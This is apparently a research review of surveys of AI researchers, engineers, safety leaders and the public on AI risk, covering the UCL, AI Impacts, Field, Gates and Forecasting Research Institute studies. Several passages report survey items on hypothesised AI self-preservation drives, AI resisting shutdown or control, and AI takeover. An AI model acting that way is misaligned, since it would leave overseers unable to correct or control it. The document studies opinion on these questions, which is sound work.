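| Misuse | 9.9% | Wrong or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | Fake news and videos |
| Jobs | 7.1% | Mass unemployment, including office workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | People mistaking statistics for intelligence |
| General effects on society | 5.2% | Polarisation and changing relationships |
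| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims |
| Bias | 4.5% | Discrimination learned from old data |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | AI making important decisions against human interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI, human extinction |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fear that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning |

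No single worry dominated. Nearly a quarter of the answers were about people using AI badly, through malice, misuse, overuse or blind trust. Of the respondents, 1.4% weren't worried about anything, one of them because "it's just a software", and 1.0% worried that progress would slow down.

The headline figure of 3% counts only answers categorized as existential risk. An answer saying that companies were making AI too powerful to control could easily have been put under "alignment and control" instead. The last five rows of the table add up to 12.0%, which is the most that fear of advanced AI could account for in those categories. The share is lower if any answers were counted in more than one of the five, and overlap was common across the full list, where the percentages add up to about 137%. If the five categories overlapped completely, the share would be 4.0%, so between 4% and 12% of answers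 fell into at least one of them.

Even that range includes people who don't expect a catastrophe. One answer in the "advanced AI" category was "I think the most interesting one is AGI." On the other hand, "malicious use" may include some who fear an engineered pandemic, though one researcher in that category said that a rogue superintelligence was not the worry. Under any reasonable way of sorting the answers, most researchers have some other main worry.

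The 3.4% figure depends more heavily on who replied than the AI Impacts figure does. The team invited nearly 100,000 people, and the 3.4% amounts to about 126 of them. The worst-case calculation gives a range of 9% to 94% for AI Impacts and 0.1% to 96% for this survey. O'Donovan and colleagues say that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply, but they don't estimate how much this changed the results.

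Researchers' worries varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. About half (51%) agreed that it was, 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1% and 10%. People who don't expect AGI to be built have little reason to fear it. But researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so belief in AGI evidently makes some people fearful, others eager, and perhaps some both.

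Differences between researchers in companies and those in universities were mostly small. Researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They more often named hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and almost none named damage to the environment, compared with 2% in universities and research organisations. The team does not report a difference on existential risk. Comparing two groups across about 50 categories will produce a few apparent differences by chance, and the gap on jobs could be one. The differences on hype and the environment are very unlikely to be due to chance.

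Researchers in industry and universities agreed on some questions. Similar proportions of each group thought that most people don't understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. In industry, 43% supported making companies get explicit permission before training on someone's text or images, compared with 47% in universities. Tech Brew (2025) reported that academics were more likely than the British public to favour this rule.

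### A small chance and a main worry

The UCL figures can't show that researchers aren't worried about extinction, because the survey question allowed only one worry. They have still encouraged some people to conclude this. Ananya Karanam, who worked on the survey, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The ranking was much the same as the UCL team's. Misinformation came first, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, then dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), dictators using AI to control their people (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). A catastrophe caused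 by a powerful AI with badly chosen goals ranked seventh for extreme concern.

In the survey that critics accuse of exaggerating the risk of extinction, respondents put misinformation well ahead of rogue AI, and the same sample's median estimate was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This is the best evidence that the two surveys are compatible. They seem to disagree mainly because one headline gives a probability and the other a ranking. Differences between the samples may also matter, since the UCL team's wider group may think less about where the technology is heading.

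A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than any plausible estimate for fraud or biased hiring. If researchers ranked their worries by expected deaths, nearly everyone who believed the 5% figure would put extinction first. Evidently most of them rank them by something else, such as how soon the harm will come. Some respondents may also have given 5% without really believing it. Nobody can say how many did, because neither survey asked the same people for both a probability of extinction and a single main worry.

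Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. A researcher who gave one of those answers might still consider extinction possible, but think that most of the public has the wrong idea of how it could happen.

Many researchers seem to hold mixed views. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only about 21% were simply positive. In the UCL survey itself, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. These results are consistent with many researchers expecting AI to do a great deal of good while also seeing some chance that it ends in disaster.

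### Whether opinion has shifted since

Researchers answered both surveys before AI agents could reliably finish a day's work in software, and at least two years before the attack on Hugging Face. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the results, which would at least show whether the previous year's shift continued, still appear to be unpublished. In July 2025 Grace said that they should be out soon, in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), a forum post asking for newer figures. That October Grace still described them as "coming soon", and the AI Impacts blog did not list them in January 2026.

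Researchers were divided on how fast AI should develop when they last answered these surveys. In the 2023 round, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, but only 5% chose "much slower". A year later, the UCL team asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and about four in ten disagreed while 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. Neither question included an option to stop development.

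A survey reported on 7 November 2026 found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is at least 15 points above the 35% from 2023, which suggests a larger change, although the difference may not reflect an equal rise in support for slowing down.

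However, the earlier figure came from a question about which pace would make people optimistic, which doesn't measure support for a slowdown. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any slowdown would affect every project equally. A researcher might feel better about the future under that assumption but oppose a slowdown in practice because they expect some countries to ignore it. Another might support a slowdown while expecting little from it.

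The comparison also depends on who took part. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of a group with views fairly common in the AI safety community put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, about twice the share in AI Impacts' survey. A survey that drew heavily on such people could find a majority for slowing down even if opinion in the rest of the field had not changed. Asking a similar sample of conference authors the 2023 question again would be a much better test of whether opinion has changed.

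## How concern differs by job and closeness to the technology

Closeness to AI development helps distinguish AI researchers from the public, who expect less benefit from AI and usually rate its risks higher, but it predicts concern much less reliably among practitioners. People who assume that it does predict concern explain the link in opposite ways. Some say those who work closely with AI are calm because they see every day how often it fails, and that only outsiders imagine it taking over. Others say those who work closely with it are frightened because they can see what is coming, and some staff at frontier labs have indeed issued public warnings.

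### Doubt among missile engineers

The best-known theory about how closeness to a technology affects confidence in it comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of how American engineers established the accuracy of nuclear missile guidance. Nobody could test a missile under the conditions of a nuclear war, so every figure for its accuracy depended on assumptions. The engineers who produced the figures knew those assumptions, had doubts about them, and were less confident than people who only used the figures.

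The greatest doubt came from people who opposed the missiles or preferred another weapon. The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) recounts how Barry Goldwater, who favoured bombers, made the missiles' accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) describes doubt about a technology as fairly high among the people closest to the production of knowledge about it, lowest among those at a middle distance, and highest among those furthest away. The low point in the middle is the certainty trough. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect that those closest to a technology will trust it most and those who know nothing about it will fear it most.

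Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab designs a test of whether a model obeys its operators. She knows how few situations the test covers and how easily a different wording might have changed the result. A product manager at another company reads that the model passed and builds a service on it. A critic who thinks the whole approach is mistaken doesn't believe the result. If the theory holds for AI, the manager should be the most confident of the three.

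Real people are harder to place by closeness alone. LeCun is very close to the technology, but his company is trying to replace large language models, much as Goldwater wanted bombers instead of missiles. According to the blog post, the original graph has a similar problem because its horizontal axis mixes closeness with politics. Goldwater's distance from the laboratory was not the only reason he doubted the missiles.

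The theory is also about doubt rather than fear, so even if AI has a certainty trough, it would not show who is frightened. Yampolskiy is almost certain that AI will cause a catastrophe and LeCun is almost certain that it won't, so they would be at the same height on MacKenzie's graph. Doubt can also make people more or less worried, depending on what they doubt. A researcher who distrusts safety tests has more reason to worry about AI, while one who distrusts forecasts of superintelligence has less.

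### Whether distance lends enchantment

O'Donovan and colleagues, citing MacKenzie, conclude that their survey supports the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology. The phrase is associated with the sociologist Harry Collins, who argued that scientific findings look more certain to people further from the laboratory. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) quoted the same conclusion from the team's earlier report.

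The published analysis doesn't test this hypothesis. The team asked how far respondents' jobs involved AI. About 75% answered "mostly", 20% "somewhat" and 5% "slightly", while 32 people answered "not at all". The paper compares respondents by gender, sector, belief in AGI, optimism and opinion of the public's knowledge, but it doesn't compare their worries by how far their jobs involved AI. It also doesn't report how certain anyone was. The summary of the earlier report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists 13 findings, none of which compares certainty at different distances from the technology.

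The survey does show that researchers disagree with one another, but people can disagree without being uncertain. For example, 50 researchers might be sure that AGI is inevitable and another 50 sure that it isn't.

Some of the team's other results point the other way. Asked whether companies should need permission to train AI on people's work, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Many members of the public may never have thought about the question, so this is weak evidence about certainty. But if "enchantment" means enthusiasm, the researchers are more enchanted. 87% of them thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public. And 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

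The team could test the hypothesis better with the data it already has. About 3,200 respondents had jobs that mostly involved AI, and about 850 had jobs that somewhat involved it. If the first group were more uncertain, more of them might have answered "neither" when asked whether AGI is inevitable. With groups this large, a difference of four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The test would still be limited, because everyone in the sample had written a paper in an AI-related field, and the managers and customers whom the hypothesis places in the trough are missing.

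### Dread and unfamiliarity

Another body of research, known as the psychometric account of risk, deals with concern itself. In the 1970s psychologists began asking people to rate hazards on scales such as how deadly they are, whether exposure is voluntary, and how well science understands them. The answers tend to fall along two dimensions. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem catastrophic and impossible to control. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects.

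Dread helps explain why experts and the public often disagree about risk. When Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first. Experts put it 20th and cars first. The experts' judgements followed estimates of annual deaths much more closely, while the other groups gave more weight to dread.

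Advanced AI seems likely to score high on both dimensions. It is new, few people understand it, and the worst outcome would kill everyone, including those who never agreed to take the risk. AI researchers, however, are familiar with the technology. Someone who spends the week trying to stop a model from miscounting spreadsheet rows may find it hard to imagine the same model overthrowing a government.

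The researcher could still be wrong. Experts had good reason to rank cars as riskier than nuclear power because they could count the deaths, but nobody has statistics on human extinction. Experts also tend to regard some risks, such as smoking and obesity, as more serious than the public does, according to research reviewed in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025). The same paper cites a survey in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, as well as other studies that linked familiarity with AI to greater trust.

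Brauner and colleagues used the psychometric method to compare how 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public see AI. They wrote 71 short scenarios, ranging from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

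The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good. Suppose an expert and a member of the public both give a medical AI system 6 out of 10 for benefit and 5 for risk. If the member of the public weighs the two equally, the system scores 6 − 5 = 1. If the expert gives risk half as much weight, it scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. They agree on the system's benefit and risk, but the expert favors it much more. The weights are invented, but the example shows why more information about AI might not close the gap.

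### Researchers and the public

American surveys show a similar gap in optimism. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues reported for Pew in 2025 that 76% of AI experts surveyed in 2024 expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among American adults, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected harm and a third were unsure. Among experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. Pew cautions that the expert results represent only the 1,013 experts who responded.

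These questions are a poor measure of concern about catastrophe, because an expert can expect a higher salary and better medical care and still fear one. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the experts, despite their optimism, wanted more regulation, as the public did.

Bao and colleagues separate risk from benefit more clearly in their survey of AI scientists. They used a statistical method to group respondents with similar patterns of answers, and did the same for a sample of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results.

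| View of AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be simply positive, but they were also about twice as likely to see both high risks and high benefits. If the sceptics also saw high risks, as the label suggests, about half of each sample saw high risks (50% of scientists and 47% of the public), and the two groups differ mainly in how much good they expect from AI.

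The most direct comparison of views on extinction comes from Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023 they asked 118 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 396 registered US voters about 18 possible harms from advanced AI, including biased decisions, terrorist weapons, a financial meltdown and human extinction. Respondents estimated how likely each harm was within the next decade or two and how much damage it would do.

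The voters gave higher ratings on both measures, and in the statistical model the gap was about twice as large for damage as for likelihood. They also rated existential risks as more likely than the experts did, and were especially worried about the damage from deliberate misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons. This fits the psychometric account fairly well, since such attacks are the kind of hazard people dread. But both groups considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical harms, and much more damaging if they happened.

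Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't claim to know which group is closer to the truth. The voters may be reacting to frightening topics, or the experts may have reasons to play down risks they are helping to create. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to AI. The experts averaged 32 years old and 84% were men, while the voters averaged 44 and included nearly as many women as men.

The expert sample is a bigger problem. The team emailed 8,000 researchers and only 1.5% completed the survey, a tenth of the response rate AI Impacts achieved that year. The team also put "Societal-Scale AI Risks" in the subject line, whereas AI Impacts avoided mentioning risk. The true gap between experts and voters is wider than the survey found if worried researchers were more likely to open the email, and narrower if researchers tired of exaggerated warnings were more likely to reply.

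The experts gave lower estimates of risk than the voters, but they did not trust AI companies more. Only about 15% of them thought companies should manage most of the risks, compared with about 26% of voters. More than half of each group preferred international treaties and organisations. The voters were more in favour of slowing development.

### Developers and AI engineers

During the 2010s, fear of AI could easily seem to come from people who didn't build it. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traces a series of warnings between 2014 and 2018 from famous intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs whose knowledge of AI was, in his view, questionable. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 British AI specialists, mostly about the same period. They complained that hype made people expect or fear more than the field could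 deliver, though many admitted slightly exaggerating their own promises to win funding.

AI Impacts' first survey of researchers showed in 2016 that some of them thought a catastrophe was possible, as did the famous outsiders who may have shaped the public debate.

Software developers in general seemed fairly relaxed about AI in 2018. More than 100,000 of them took part in Stack Overflow's survey that year, and about 73% of those who answered the question were more excited about AI's possibilities than worried about its dangers. Yet about 28% chose the singularity, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, as the most dangerous aspect of advanced AI. That looks like much more concern than in the UCL survey, where 3.4% named existential risk.

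Most of that difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. Stack Overflow had developers choose from four dangers: the singularity, algorithms that make important decisions, changing definitions of fairness, and the automation of jobs. If developers had picked at random, 25% would have chosen the singularity, and those who did choose it may still have thought it very unlikely. UCL's respondents had no list to choose from.

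By 2025 Stack Overflow's survey questions had moved on to the AI tools developers used at work. More respondents distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%), and the most experienced developers were the most distrustful. Although more developers were using the tools, 60% viewed them favourably, down from more than 70% in the two previous years. Familiarity evidently doesn't always make people more comfortable with a technology. But a developer who has stopped trusting AI to write a database query may conclude that it is too unreliable to be dangerous, or too unreliable to be given more power.

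AI engineers, who work with models more closely than most developers, have given far more alarming estimates. In a 2023 poll by Amplify Partners, the investment firm behind the AI engineering survey, their average p(doom) was close to 40%. The sample is a bigger concern than the firm's motives, since a technology investor has little obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. Respondents chose to take part, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to do so.

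An average can also be misleading when opinions are far apart. If 60 out of 100 engineers say 5% and the other 40 say 90%, the average is 39%, but the median is 5%, the same as the median for AI Impacts' conference authors. The poll is good evidence that some AI engineers gave very high numbers, but not that a typical AI engineer expects a 40% chance of doom.

### Safety leaders

Leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey in February 2026, before a summit on the subject. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

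| Group | Date | What they estimated | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI conferences and journals | 2023 | An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines can do every task | 5% | 9% |
| AI engineers | 2023 | p(doom) | – | about 40% |
| Safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The three questions differ. The one for safety leaders didn't specify that AI had to be the cause, so some respondents may have included nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The leaders also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control, and thought that might not be a bad future. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI improved a great deal in that time.

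Even so, a fivefold gap between the medians is too large to attribute to wording alone without good evidence. Closeness to the technology doesn't explain it well, since a safety leader may run a policy organisation and never train a model, while many conference authors train models every week. Selection is a more obvious explanation. If safety organisations hired only people who already put the risk at 10% or more, the median among their staff would be at least 10% even if nobody learned anything new in the job. But selection doesn't show that the safety leaders are wrong, just as cancer specialists' choice to study cancer is no reason to ignore them.

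The safety leaders also disagreed among themselves. Their risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. That 36-point spread is much wider than the 20-point gap between their median and the conference authors' median. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to estimate a higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation.

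A high estimate did not necessarily mean that rogue AI was a respondent's top priority. Asked how their community should change its use of resources, 73% wanted more to go towards preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing a takeover by AI itself, mainly because of those who expected AGI later. Some may have thought that this danger already received a large share, so their answers don't show that they considered it less serious.

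## Whether knowing the safety arguments explains the split

People who worry about AI often suspect that their unworried colleagues have never properly heard the case for danger. This is plainly wrong about the best-known sceptics, since LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor have been answering that case in public for years, but it could be right about the many practitioners who train vision models or maintain databases and have never had a reason to read about superintelligence. If so, those who know the arguments should be more concerned than those who don't, and explaining the arguments should change many minds.

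### What Field's respondents knew

Field surveyed AI experts to measure how much they know about safety research and whether that knowledge correlates with concern. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About 10% replied, and two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics.

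Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from safety research. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 63% for instrumental convergence, and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

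Of the respondents, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the term, so Field's abstract is wrong to say that only 21% had heard of it.

Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least three in ten therefore accepted something like the conclusion without knowing the term well. Many didn't know terms from their own field well either. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training examples.

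### Tools and agents

Field also asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
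| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
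| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers' answers differ from the other groups' on most of these statements, but apparently only seven of the ten answered. Every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for instance). Academics and people in industry gave similar answers to most of the statements.

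Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People who regard AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. They also want AGI sooner. People who regard it as an "uncontrollable agent" compare future AI to a species rather than a tool, expect it to resist control and want developers to be more cautious.

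These are tendencies rather than two camps. Field found them by checking which answers were correlated, and the correlations were often weak. The correlation between the belief that AGI is too distant to worry about and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.33, so either answer accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other. Many people held a mixture of views. If 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think those risks are overstated, at least 20% think both.

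### Familiarity and concern

Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. Some evidence supports this. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

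Field overstates the link between familiarity and concern by calling it strong. The largest correlation, between knowing about instrumental convergence and trusting the off switch, was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was almost unrelated to familiarity, with correlations of −0.06 for the alignment problem, 0.06 for scalable oversight and 0.09 for instrumental convergence. Field also marks correlations as small as 0.10 as statistically significant, but in a sample of 111 a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be significant.

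A small number of safety researchers could have produced much of the pattern. Suppose they make up 8% of those who answered, and that they score 2.3 points higher than everyone else for familiarity with instrumental convergence, on a scale from 0 to 4, and 1.7 points lower on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Suppose also that familiarity and opinion are unrelated among everyone else. The covariance across the whole sample is then 0.08 × 0.92 × 2.3 × (−1.7), or about −0.29. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two answers, roughly 1.35 and 1.19, gives a correlation of −0.18, compared with the −0.23 that Field reported. The familiarity figures are assumptions, but the calculation shows how little evidence the survey may provide about ordinary researchers.

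It is also unclear whether the knowledge or the concern came first. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, whose applicants were probably worried already and would have learned the vocabulary there. An engineer who thinks the danger is science fiction has little reason to read about scalable oversight, so her scepticism could explain her ignorance of it.

A sceptic could use the same data to argue that worry comes from not knowing enough about machine learning. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. People who knew about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised statistical tool, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). People who did not know about instrumental convergence were also more likely to say this, but the correlation was weaker (0.14) and could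 easily be due to chance.

Gates's interviews give some reason to doubt the sceptic's claim that only people who don't understand the technology are worried. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that researchers who accepted two central safety arguments tended to have published more influential work and to be at higher-ranked universities. The correlation with university rank was 0.37 among 67 academics, though it may be partly luck, because Gates tested a great many correlations without correcting for their number.

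### A short reading

Unlike a correlation, an experiment can separate cause from effect. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four passages that took less than five minutes to read, then asked about the nine statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell, on alignment, and two others came from Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction.

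Respondents became very slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant effect from any passage. Respondents rated Russell's passage the most convincing. One complained about a passage: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

The experiment was too small to detect modest effects. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Because their answers varied so much, the averages of two groups would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale for the difference to be statistically significant. The result counts against the idea that reading a few pages can make a sceptic worried about AI. It doesn't show that hearing the arguments makes no difference, and many respondents had presumably heard some of them before.

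### An hour of conversation

Gates gave researchers much longer to think about the arguments, interviewing 97 of them in February and March 2022. Nearly all were chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates paid them for conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, but Gates has said that the response rate was very low and that this tilted the sample towards friendly people.

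Gates put two arguments to the researchers, and asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. The first argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, so at least some of this was new to many of them.

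At some point in the conversation, 55 of the researchers accepted the alignment argument, while 40 never did. They split 55 to 36 on the argument about shutdown. At least 18 both accepted and rejected the alignment argument within the same hour.

Prior knowledge of AI alignment made only a small difference to whether researchers accepted the alignment argument. Of the 55 who accepted it, 30 had never heard of AI alignment before. A little over half of the newcomers accepted the argument, compared with a little over 60% of those who knew the term. Gates calls the link weak but fairly robust. Whether researchers expected AGI at all mattered more. Gates found that believing it would happen was close to a prerequisite for concern, though many who believed it still rejected the arguments.

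Those who weren't convinced said that engineers would solve alignment in the normal course of development, that testing would catch the faults, that people would supervise the system, or that nobody would give it such a badly designed goal. Narayanan and Kapoor later made similar points at much greater length. If people who have just heard an argument raise the same objections as people who have studied it for years, ignorance probably isn't the only cause of the disagreement.

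Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months after the interviews, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. But Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved. About 60% of those who had never accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 45% of those who had, so the 51% can't be read as the share who were persuaded. The interview data are also fairly rough, because one person classified most of the answers and Gates skipped some questions when a researcher seemed frustrated.

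In a later pilot study, reported in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 authors from leading machine-learning conferences to rate introductory texts and a talk on AI safety. The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field, and gave the highest ratings to a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They gave low ratings to more philosophical essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people already worried about AI tend to admire. Many wanted evidence rather than speculation and disliked the emphasis on extinction.

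Several readers of the study pointed out that a person can like a text without being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's posts barely discuss catastrophe, so a researcher could agree with nearly all of them and remain unworried. The complaint about missing evidence is more informative, because the researchers who made it understood that the argument was about future systems and didn't think such an argument was enough.

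### An audience at Harvard

People can change their estimates of AI risk after a single event. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 audience members' estimates from before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

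The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Estimates rose most among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, by an average of 12 percentage points. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 32 who knew a great deal, the average rose by only three points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

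Newcomers' estimates moved a good deal, while people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. This fits the claim that people are unconcerned because they haven't heard the arguments. But if hearing the arguments permanently raised people's estimates, those who had heard them many times should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and Kestin and Soares found no significant difference. The effect of a talk may fade, or the newcomers who came may have been unusually worried to begin with.

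The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and its median estimate before the talk was ten times that of AI Impacts' researchers. Only eight of the 89 were academics or academic researchers. The speaker also helped measure the talk's effect, so some listeners may have felt that they ought to agree. Even if the talk caused the whole 12-point increase, that increase is small compared with the gap between practitioners who say 1% and those who say 90%.

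### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough test took place over two months, in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were seriously worried, and paid close attention to whether they understood each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the test. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

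Most of the participants were not AI practitioners in the ordinary sense. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts on subjects related to existential risk. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them, and others came from the wider community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

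The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, while the worried participants spent 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century, along with other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise the other person's views and then look for evidence that would change their own.

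The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Sceptics before | Sceptics after | Worried group before | Worried group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Average | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics barely changed their estimates, and not all in the same direction. Six of the worried participants lowered theirs and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one clearly credited new evidence about the danger itself, concerning how often other species have died out since humans arrived.

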